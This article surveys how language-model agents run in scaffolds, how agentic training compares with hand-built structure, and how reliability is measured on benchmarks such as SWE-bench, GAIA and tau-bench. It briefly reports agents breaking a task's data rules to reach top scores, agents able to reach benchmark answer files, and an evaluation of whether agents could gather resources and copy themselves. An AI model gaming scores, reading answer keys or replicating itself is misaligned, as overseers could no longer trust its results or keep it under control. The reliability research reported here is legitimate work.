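# Language models in agent scaffolds and models trained for agentic tasks: reliability and failures

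## What is an agent scaffold, and what is a model trained to act?

A large language model is a program that takes text and continues it. An agent, in the sense common since 2023, is a language model that a second program, the scaffold (many developers say "harness"), runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. The scaffold includes everything around the model: prompts, tools, the handling of the conversation so far, retries, and stopping rules. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents, as are systems that search the web for an answer or operate a phone by tapping on its screen.

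Developers can improve such an agent by adding structure to the scaffold, for instance a fixed plan or a second model call that criticises the output of the first. They can also train the model itself on long tasks with tools, so that it plans and recovers from mistakes without a script. Some researchers argue that adding structure to the scaffold produces brittle systems and that dependable autonomy has to come from training. The dispute is hard to settle because every trained agent still runs in some scaffold.

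### The agent loop

In a bare model call, the model receives text and returns text. Someone who asks for help with a failing test this way may get a good correction, but the model has not opened the file or run any code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* distinguishes the two cases by tools, since without them the model can only respond with text.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces one example request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Before the first model call, the scaffold builds the context, which is all the text the model will receive and is much longer than the request. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) says that Codex's context contains general instructions, a definition of each tool with its parameters, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user, the current directory,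 and finally the request.

The model's first reply is a request to run the test command. This request is only text, in a format that the scaffold can parse into a tool name and arguments. The scaffold checks the request against its permission rules, runs the command, and appends the output (three failures) to the conversation. If a rule had forbidden the command, the scaffold would have sent the model a rejection message instead of the output. The scaffold then calls the model again with the conversation so far. The second reply is a request to read the source file and the test file. The third is a request to edit the source file and rerun the tests. The scaffold does both, and the three tests that failed now pass. The fourth reply is a sentence reporting the fix. It contains no tool request, so the scaffold stops.

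The model retains nothing between calls, so Codex resends the whole conversation each time. If every step adds about *c* tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the *k*-th call sends roughly *kc* tokens, and *n* calls send *cn*(*n*+1)/2 in total. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth. However, the server caches its earlier computation and reuses it when a new prompt begins with exactly the old prompt, so the computation needed to run the model grows only linearly. This is a strong reason for a scaffold to add to the history without changing earlier messages. For example, when a user changes the working directory during a Codex session, the scaffold adds a new message about the change instead of correcting the old one.

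A scaffold cannot keep appending text indefinitely, because each model has a context window, which limits how much text it can read at one step. Codex and Claude Code handle this by compaction, in which the scaffold replaces old parts of the conversation with a summary once the conversation passes a threshold. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold inserts into every request. Starace (2026) used a cruder method in some runs of *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, an experiment with five models and three scaffolds, cutting the input at 200,000 tokens and dropping the oldest tool records first.

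The scaffold also decides when to stop, at least formally. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent. A cap of two tool-using turns would have ended the auth.ts session before the edit. Otherwise the loop runs until the model produces a reply with no tool call, and the scaffold then records a success, which means only that the loop ended normally. The basic loop does not compare the model's closing sentence with the state of the files unless a developer adds that check. In the example, the tests ran after the edit only because the model made a tool call to run them.

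Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, give this arrangement a compact notation. An agent is a pair ⟨*M*, *H*⟩, where *M* is the model (or several models) and *H* the scaffold, and *H* has six parts:

- an observation interface, which determines what the model gets to see, such as test output or file contents
- a context manager, which assembles the prompt and trims it
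- a control loop, which calls the model again or stops
- an action interface, which defines the possible tool calls and executes them
- a store for state and files that must outlast a single call
- a layer for verification and governance, which includes permission rules and any checks on the result

A very small scaffold may have almost nothing in the last two places. It still needs the other four.

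### From a hundred lines to several model calls per action

The coding agent mini-SWE-agent, from researchers at Princeton and Stanford, shows how small a scaffold can be. Its agent class is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model a single tool, the command line. In the version described in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025), the program searches the model's reply for a command instead of using the model provider's tool-calling format. It then runs the command, appends the output and repeats the process. Each command runs in a fresh process, so changing directory in one step does not affect the next. The history is strictly linear, and the record of the run is identical to the text the model received.

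The same group had earlier built SWE-agent, which gave the model special tools and interfaces. The developers explain on the *Mini SWE Agent* page that, as models became more capable, a useful agent no longer needed much of that apparatus. Mini-SWE-agent is a minimal scaffold, meaning a plain action loop with one or a few general tools. Such a scaffold is also convenient for comparing models. The main leaderboard of SWE-bench, a test of coding agents, ranks whole systems, from simple loops to elaborate arrangements with several attempts and a reviewing stage. The maintainers therefore set up a separate ranking in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent.

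Claude Code is a more elaborate scaffold. Instead of one command line, it has separate typed tools, each with defined inputs, for reading, editing and writing files, searching by file name or content, running commands, and using the web. It also has long prompts, permission modes and automatic compaction. To keep the main conversation short, it can start subagents, which are fresh model conversations that work on part of the task and return only their final answer. OpenCode, an open-source agent for the terminal, is built in a broadly similar way but accepts models from many providers. Claude Code may be called a native scaffold, meaning one that a model's own developer builds and ships for it.

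The control flow remains simple despite all this machinery. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, compares Claude Code and Codex with its usual scaffolds in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). One of those scaffolds is ReAct, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Codex is much like ReAct with a better file-editing tool, and Claude Code's main agent is also a simple loop. The larger differences are that the prompts are far more detailed and tell the model to keep to-do lists, and that each company has tuned its scaffold to its own models.

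Triframe, METR's other scaffold, makes three kinds of model call before every action. An advisor call works out a strategy, several parallel actor calls each propose an action, and several rater calls compare the proposals. The scaffold executes only the highest-rated action. With three actors and three raters, a single shell command takes seven model calls. Starace based a looser design, the Planner-Actor-Rater scaffold, on Triframe. In it, a planner splits the task into parts, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater reviews progress and either sends the work back or declares it finished. A third design in the same experiment has two phases. The model first writes a plan without access to tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt that contains the plan. In all three designs, a person has decided in advance how to divide the work into steps such as planning, acting and judging,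 and in what order the steps run.

### Training a model to act

Agentic training teaches a model to act by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. It uses trajectories, which are full records of agent runs, including the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate chosen trajectories. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Many developers use SFT first and then RL. In *OmegaUse*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a Baidu model of the same name to operate phones and desktop computers. They used SFT to teach the format of clicks and keystrokes and the basic logic of tasks, then RL to improve where the model clicks and how it orders its steps.

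Models differ widely in how much agentic training they have had. A model trained mainly for conversation can still serve in an agent. The first popular agents of 2023, including Auto-GPT, used such models and relied on the surrounding framework to turn their answers into actions. Other models have had more agentic training, in the form of general training in tool use. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the move towards trained agents, cites OpenAI's o3, which learned when and how to call tools while reasoning, and Moonshot's K2, whose developers synthesised tool-use trajectories on a large scale and then applied RL.

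Some developers train a model for the scaffold it ships with. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka considers some training of this kind usually beneficial and gives the example of OpenAI, which kept GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.3-Codex as separate variants. METR used plain GPT-5 to compare the Codex and Triframe scaffolds, and acknowledged that GPT-5-Codex might be much better at using the Codex scaffold. Developers also adapt scaffolds to models. According to Bolin, Codex comes with instruction files for particular models, including one for GPT-5.2-Codex.

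### Scaffolding and training as two axes

It is tempting to put all of this on a single line that runs from hand-built agents to trained ones. Sang and colleagues come close to doing so. They write the action of a "pipeline-based" agent as

*a* = *f*<sub>pipeline</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub>)

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the model's policy, its probabilities of producing one output or another given what it has read, θ stands for the weights, and *f* is the external logic that constrains the result. For a "model-native" agent they write π<sub>agent</sub> ≡ π<sub>θ</sub>, so that the behaviour of the agent simply is the behaviour of the model.

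Equating the model with the agent makes it clear enough where the skill lies, but it is never quite accurate for a running system, because some program has to show the model the state of the world and execute the actions it outputs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "GUI agent" (an agent that works through a graphical user interface) normally refers to the full system, including external tools, while their own work is about training the model. The other definition is broad enough to count a prompt as a pipeline, so the survey classifies ReAct as a pipeline, alongside systems with external planners and memory databases. A model trained extensively with RL and run in a ReAct loop would then belong to both classes.

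The difficulty goes away if we treat the amount of hand-built structure and the amount of agentic training as separate quantities. An agent can have a little or a lot of either. A conversational model can run in a bare loop or in an intricate workflow like those built around GPT-4o in many 2024 systems. A recent model with heavy agentic training can run in mini-SWE-agent or in an elaborate scaffold, such as the Planner-Actor-Rater design in which Starace placed Claude Opus 4.7.

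Starace's study keeps the models fixed and changes the scaffold, so a difference between two scaffolds for one model is evidence about the scaffolds. Differences between the models are harder to attribute to agentic training, because models also differ in size, data and much else. Isolating the effect of that training requires comparing the same base model before and after it, in the same scaffold. The effects of scaffold and training may also interact, since a model can do well in a scaffold simply because it was trained there. Partly for this reason, mini-SWE-agent's developers recommend it for training, to avoid overfitting a model to one particular scaffold.

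### The case for training and an early reply

*UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the fullest arguments against hand-built structure. It presents a model from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that works from screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. The usual GUI agent at the time was a framework in which a commercial model did the planning, separate modules located buttons on the screen and stored memories, and prompts and scripts connected the parts. The paper calls such systems "design-driven" and identifies three problems with them. Developers must rewrite the rules and prompts by hand whenever an interface or a task changes. The agent does not improve with experience, because new experience rarely reaches the model's weights. And because the modules are linked by bridging code, an error in any module can derail the run, and finding the faulty one takes an expert.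 The paper argues that a trained model avoids all three problems because a single set of weights handles perception, reasoning, memory and action, and new data improves the whole.

In their survey, Sang and colleagues extend this criticism beyond graphical interfaces. They argue that pipelines are "both rigid and brittle" because the order of execution is fixed in advance and the system struggles when circumstances don't fit it. They expect learned planning, tool use and memory to replace engineered versions, just as features learned from data replaced filters designed by engineers in image recognition.

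How well these criticisms apply depends on the scaffold. Qin and colleagues were writing about scaffolds with four or five components, where upkeep and mismatched modules are real problems. Those criticisms mostly don't apply to a hundred-line loop with one tool, which has no fixed plan to go wrong and no separate modules to conflict. The criticism that scaffolds don't learn applies more broadly, but it is less decisive because a trained model doesn't learn from use either. Its weights stay fixed until someone trains it again. Scaffolds can also change with experience. Claude Code saves notes as it works and loads them at the start of later sessions, and Guo and colleagues describe recent projects that search automatically for better scaffold configurations.

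Advocates of training agents end to end acknowledge its difficulties. Each module in a framework can learn from a separate, fairly simple dataset, but an end-to-end agent needs records of complete tasks that combine perception, reasoning and action. Qin and colleagues note that people have almost never recorded such data, and they acknowledge that the trained GUI agents of early 2025 often fell short in practical use. Zhang and colleagues criticize pipelines because errors accumulate from one component to the next, but they add that training these agents can be unstable and that practice environments are hard to supply in quantity.

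In 2023, before most models trained to act existed, participants in an online discussion about how openly researchers should share what they know of language model capabilities disagreed about the value of scaffolds. One doubted that scaffolding achieved anything that good prompting could not, outside of contrived tasks. Another pointed to Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by reading a text description of the game and writing code to act in it. Voyager did much better than Auto-GPT, and its paper showed that parts of the scaffold mattered by removing them one at a time. This participant granted that an agent trained end to end could be better, but argued mainly from cost. Training is expensive, and for many tasks someone will build a clumsy scaffold that works passably before anyone trains a model to do the task well. Running a model costs so much less than training one that even a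 wasteful number of calls might be a competitive way to match a stronger system. The participant thought this advantage would perhaps disappear at some level of capability, and soonest for work that is hard to divide into smaller tasks.

The sceptic accepted the example but argued that scaffolds were popular because most people outside the large laboratories could not train a frontier model, so they worked on what they could change. In the sceptic's view, a laboratory that wanted a good agent would probably use a lot of reinforcement learning and then add a lighter scaffold. Codex and Claude Code, which run their developers' own models in simple loops, seem to fit that prediction. The other side can fairly answer that passable scaffolds came first.

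Even advocates of training expect the scaffold to remain. Sang and colleagues think its job will shift from making up for what the model cannot do to supplying what any agent needs, such as standard connections to tools, identity checks and a way to trace what went wrong. Guo and colleagues likewise see the question for the future as how much behaviour the model should learn and how much should stay in the software around it.

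Five benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, supply much of the evidence on where that division now lies.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve one of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, after human reviewers screened the issues for clarity | The project's tests pass |
| SWE-bench Pro | Resolve issues that need longer changes, in larger codebases and several programming languages | The project's tests pass |
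| GAIA | Answer one of 466 questions that call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, at three levels of difficulty | The answer matches the reference |
| tau-bench | Help a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, through conversation and tool calls, under a written company policy | The company's database ends in the correct state |
| MLE-bench | Enter one of 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle | The entry would have won a medal against the human competitors |

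## What does reliability mean for an agent, and how reliable are agents now?

Benchmarks like these usually report pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt. This is a poor guide to whether an agent can work unsupervised, because it doesn't measure how the agent will do on longer tasks or whether it would solve the same task again.

### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the run succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. An agent that errs on 2% of steps completes a 100-step task about 13% of the time, since 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.13. To complete it 90% of the time, the agent would have to err on no more than about one step in a thousand.

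Recovering from errors can make an agent much more reliable. If the agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.4% of steps leave lasting damage, and the probability of success over 100 steps rises to 0.996<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.67, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before. Feedback from the environment, such as a failing test or an error message, helps the agent notice errors. But an agent that has misread the request may see clean results at every step, and one that has refunded the wrong customer may be unable to get the money back.

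The exact figures depend on the assumption that errors are independent, which is false for real agents. One misunderstanding can produce dozens of wrong steps, while a search in the wrong directory may do no harm. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If the error rate per step is 0.5% on half the tasks in a benchmark and 3.5% on the other half, the average is still 2%. But over 100 steps the agent succeeds on 61% of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones, or 32% overall, compared with 13% if the error rate were 2% on every task.

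METR's time horizons offer a check against real agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the agent succeeds half the time. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord revisits his earlier proposal that agents fail at a constant rate per unit of this human time. If human time stands in for the number of subtasks, this is the formula *p*<sup>*n*</sup> again. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>, where *T* is the 50% horizon and works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. The idea is appealing because *T* alone determines the whole curve. For example, the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of *T*.

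Ord now thinks the constant failure rate is probably wrong. Gus Hamilton fitted the Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve from survival analysis, to METR's data. Under this curve, the chance of success is 2<sup>−(*t*/*T*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>, where *k* = 1 gives a constant failure rate and a lower *k* means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for humans was about 0.37. Newer models failed less often at every stage, but their *k* had hardly changed.

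With *k* at 0.6, an agent succeeds on about 20% of tasks four times as long as its horizon, compared with 6% under a constant rate. On short tasks, its predicted success is lower than under a constant rate. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of up to about half a minute, compared with nine minutes under a constant rate. Ord warns against relying on such figures. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer, and there is not enough data to choose between them. Nobody therefore knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

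An agent's failure rate can fall during a run even if the agent doesn't grow more careful, because tasks vary in difficulty. Agents fail early on the hard tasks, so the runs that continue are mostly on easy ones.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An average success rate of 80% can describe two different agents. One has an 80% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task. Over three attempts, it solves a given task at least once 99% of the time (1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup>) and all three times 51% of the time (0.8<sup>3</sup>). The other agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, so both figures, averaged over tasks, are 80%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@k, and the chance that all *k* succeed pass^k.

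Which measure matters depends on what happens to failed attempts. If a test suite can identify a successful attempt, a developer can run the agent several times and come close to pass@k. A customer-service agent's attempts can't be filtered this way, because each one reaches a customer. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable unsupervised.

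*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) estimates both quantities from ten runs of each coding agent on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in two scaffolds. For a task with *c* successes in *m* runs, the paper estimates pass^k as the share of all sets of *k* runs that contain only successes, (*c* choose *k*)/(*m* choose *k*). It estimates pass@k as one minus the share that contain only failures, 1 − (*m* − *c* choose *k*)/(*m* choose *k*). If an agent solves a task in eight of ten runs, for example, its estimated pass^3 on that task is 56/120, or about 0.47, and its estimated pass@3 is 1. The paper then averages each estimate over all tasks.

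DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for agentic coding, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of only 15.5% in the scaffold R2E-Gym. Mistral's larger Devstral-2, in a minimal scaffold called nano-agent, had 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures. Both agents fall between the two imaginary ones. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 below 1%. Instead, it nearly always solves some tasks, almost never solves many others, and sometimes solves a sizeable group in between.

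The scaffold can affect how large that middle group is. Allowing five attempts raised Devstral-2's score by 12.7 points in nano-agent and 24.9 points in R2E-Gym, although the sampling settings also differed slightly between the two.

An agent's average score can stay stable even when its results on individual tasks vary from run to run. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper on mini-SWE-agent's predecessor, reports six runs with GPT-4 on a smaller version of SWE-bench. The agent solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of tasks in each run, but it solved 32.7% at least once across the six. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, found a similar pattern with a newer model, GLM-5.1, which it ran five times on 32 test scenarios. The model passed the formal checks every time in 15 scenarios, failed every time in one, and gave mixed results in the other 16. Its overall quality score still had a standard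 deviation of less than one point out of 100. The evaluators deliberately chose a mid-range model to expose such variation, so stronger agents would probably give mixed results in fewer than half of the scenarios.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Consistency between runs is only part of what an engineer would mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take a broader framework from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. They divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics:

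- consistency: whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar actions and cost about the same
- robustness: how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or users phrase the request differently
- predictability: how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety: how often the agent breaks rules, such as the duty to check a customer's identity, and how serious the breaches are

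The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average would hide a rare disaster.

Their measure of outcome consistency is the mean over tasks of (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which has a maximum of ¼ at *p* = ½. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from one gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent with an 80% chance on every task would score 0.36, and the one that always solves the same 80% of tasks would score 1.

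An earlier preprint estimated the variance with a different formula, which readers found to be wrong. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the old formula gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail, so four successes in five counted the same as three in five.

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this is only partly true of outcome consistency. An agent with average accuracy *a* cannot score below (2*a* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, so an agent that fails almost every task will always get a high consistency score. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an agent with 12.9% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same consistency score as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which has 79.2% accuracy. Only Gemini's score should reassure a user, because the other agent fails most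 tasks.

Predictability has two components, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. A perfectly calibrated agent solves 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on each is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding which results to check. After each task, the experimenters asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

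### What the Princeton measurements found

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model ran five times on 165 GAIA tasks and on 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. The original airline set had 50 tasks, but the study excluded 24 that contained errors such as wrong reference answers. Each benchmark had one scaffold: a ReAct-style loop for GAIA and a simple tool-calling loop for tau-bench.

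Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench, where the agent works with a fixed set of tools, and hardly at all on GAIA, where it searches the open web. The table gives results for four Gemini models and GPT-5.5. The Gemini results come from Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, and the GPT-5.5 results come from Princeton's *Agent* page for that model. "Consistency" here combines outcomes, actions and costs.

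| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA consistency | GAIA reliability | tau-bench accuracy | tau-bench consistency | tau-bench reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.86 |
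| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.89 |

How small these gains in reliability look depends partly on the scale used. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, the gap to a perfect score on GAIA shrank by about 60% for accuracy and a little under 40% for reliability. Consistency improved much less, from 0.70 to 0.75. GPT-5.5's consistency varied widely by task, and was the highest in the table on tau-bench and the lowest on GAIA. According to Princeton University, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

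Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were generally more reliable than other models, but their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy. They were not significantly more predictable on GAIA or more consistent on tau-bench. Larger models were usually better calibrated and more robust than smaller ones, but smaller models were often equally consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a larger model varies more from run to run because it has more ways to solve a problem. Smaller models may also score well on consistency because they solve fewer tasks, and repeated failure counts as consistency.

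The agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, and most of their robustness scores were close to the maximum. They had more trouble with ordinary rephrasing. When GPT-4o rewrote the instructions the way hurried users type, with abbreviations and the odd typo, some models became considerably less accurate. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%.

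Agents coped better with server failures than with typos, but the test of tool failures was probably the milder one. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls. In the published pseudocode, the software itself then retries a failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so a fault would reach the agent in only about 2% of calls. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would cope if its search tool were down for an afternoon.

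Calibration improved clearly, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, but discrimination did not keep pace. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash was better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.79 against 0.63) but worse at discrimination. Given one task it had solved and one it had failed, it reported higher confidence in the solved one only 57% of the time, compared with 77% for the older model; chance would give 50%. On tau-bench, discrimination has improved in recent models, but all the agents were overconfident, and for most of them confidence was no help in choosing which answers to accept. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance. This may be the study's most discouraging result for users who hope to check only the doubtful cases.

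The scaffold also affected these measurements. When the Princeton group audited the scaffold they had used for GAIA, they found that agents could reach the reference answers in a file in the working directory or in online copies of the benchmark. A missing software import had also made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, and an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score on it. The group fixed both problems for the final version.

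### How far identical runs differ

Variation between runs also limits how small a difference between two agents anyone can detect on a whole benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues tested every combination of model and scaffold at two temperatures, which made twelve setups, and ran each setup ten times. (Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token.) Within a setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

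This spread follows from inconsistency on single tasks. If the results on *N* tasks are independent and outcome consistency is *C*, the standard deviation of a run's score is √((1 − *C*)/(4*N*)). With 500 tasks, an outcome consistency of 0.55 gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On the 26 tasks that Princeton took from tau-bench, even a consistency of 0.8 gives more than 4 points for a single run and about 2 for an average of five. The gap of 1.3 points between Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash on tau-bench is smaller than either figure.

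Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, does not remove the variation. Rounding depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. With Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points at temperature zero. DeepSWE-preview's results in the same scaffold varied no less than before, and their average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

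Small differences have large effects because each step becomes part of the input to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues traced two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on a task from Django, a Python web framework. The outputs were identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax. The second searched the whole directory, studied the surrounding code and solved the task. Runs generally diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. They therefore expect runs to vary more on longer tasks, though they did not test this.

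Under a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* between two agents at the usual 5% significance level requires about 15.7(*s*/*d*)<sup>2</sup> runs of each agent, where *s* is the standard deviation across runs. At the median standard deviation, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from one run of each agent. The same formula applies when comparing scaffolds.

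A team that uses an agent for one job has fewer results to average than a benchmark of 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied such a case in 584 runs. The agent had to improve a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They scored the result on a million flights that the agent never saw, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.715.

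The main experiment combined three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each pairing 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. A team comparing two scaffolds on the same model with three runs of each would have ranked the weaker one higher between 28% and 44% of the time. Telling them apart properly would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Changing to a larger model, GLM-5.3, produced a clear average gain of 0.0091, but the smaller model still scored higher in 28% of comparisons between single runs.

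The variation was of some use, however. Keeping the best of three attempts, as judged on a separate set of flights, raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as using the larger model did. But this kind of selection requires checking how the agent got its score. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the task's rules on data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore rejected such runs before choosing.

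These results come from a single task and from open-weight models that a hosting service could have altered between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues also used models well below the current frontier, in scaffolds without compaction, and compaction might add variation of its own. Small samples make estimates less precise for any agent, but the size of the spread may be different for the strongest ones.

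None of these studies set out to isolate the effect of agentic training on reliability. In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that differ in much besides their training for tool use. They ran GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning, but that changes how much the model computes during a task, not its training. They also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results. They plan to test Claude Code and Codex.

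One pair of models in the Bjarnason experiment comes closer, since DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training on coding tasks. In R2E-Gym, the scaffold used for that training, the average rose from 23.9% to 34.4% at each model's recommended temperature, while the standard deviation between runs hardly changed (1.4 and 1.5 points). But at temperature zero the trained model did worse than the original (19.2% against 22.3%), so whether training raised the average depended on the temperature.

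## How do scaffolded agents fail?

Agents can fail in the same visible way for different reasons, and training cannot fix all of them. Suppose an agent sends the same query to a database a hundred times. The scaffold may have no limit on retries, the database tool may have returned part of the answer without marking it as incomplete, or the model may have failed to notice that it was making no progress. Training will not add a missing retry limit, which a developer can add in a line of code, but it can improve a model's ability to notice a lack of progress. For the partial answer, a developer could label it as incomplete, and a more careful model could check whether anything was missing.

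Failures can be sorted by whether the fault lies in the scaffold's code, the interface between scaffold and model, or the model's decisions. Published taxonomies often sort them by where they show up instead. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides failures into reasoning, control flow and action. Its control-flow group includes the "step loop", in which an agent unnecessarily repeats earlier steps. This label covers loops caused by a missing counter in the scaffold as well as loops caused by the model's bad decisions.

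Finding the cause of a failure is hard even with the full trajectory. When Bi and colleagues asked language models to diagnose failed runs, the best model, GPT-5.1, was right only 18.15% of the time. Their own tool, which converts a run into a graph of steps and checks it for specific violations, reached accuracies between 28% and 54%. The researchers had made that tool's test dataset by inserting faults into successful runs, so they knew the cause of each failure. Ordinary failures have no known cause to check a diagnosis against, so the percentages in a taxonomy of failures are judgments, by people or by models, about what went wrong.

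### The agents of 2023

Auto-GPT, released in March 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop towards goals the user typed in. At each step the model had to write its thoughts, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command, all in JSON, a strict text format for structured data. Users soon found that it repeated searches, invented new subtasks before finishing old ones, and sometimes replied in text that the scaffold could not parse. Both the scaffold and the model contributed to these failures. The code did little to stop runs that were making no progress, the JSON format was demanding for a model trained mainly for conversation, and early steps soon dropped out of the small context window. GPT-4 was also poor at judging whether it had made progress.

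ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, ran a more careful test. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) tested four simple agents on 12 tasks to learn whether such agents could gather resources, copy themselves and adapt to new circumstances, which the group called autonomous replication and adaptation. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), the tasks ranged from simple text retrieval to fine-tuning a language model, and the group argued that an agent capable of autonomous replication and adaptation would need to complete almost all of them. The four agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. The survey adds that better prompts could improve an agent considerably, as could fine-tuning, even on unrelated tasks.

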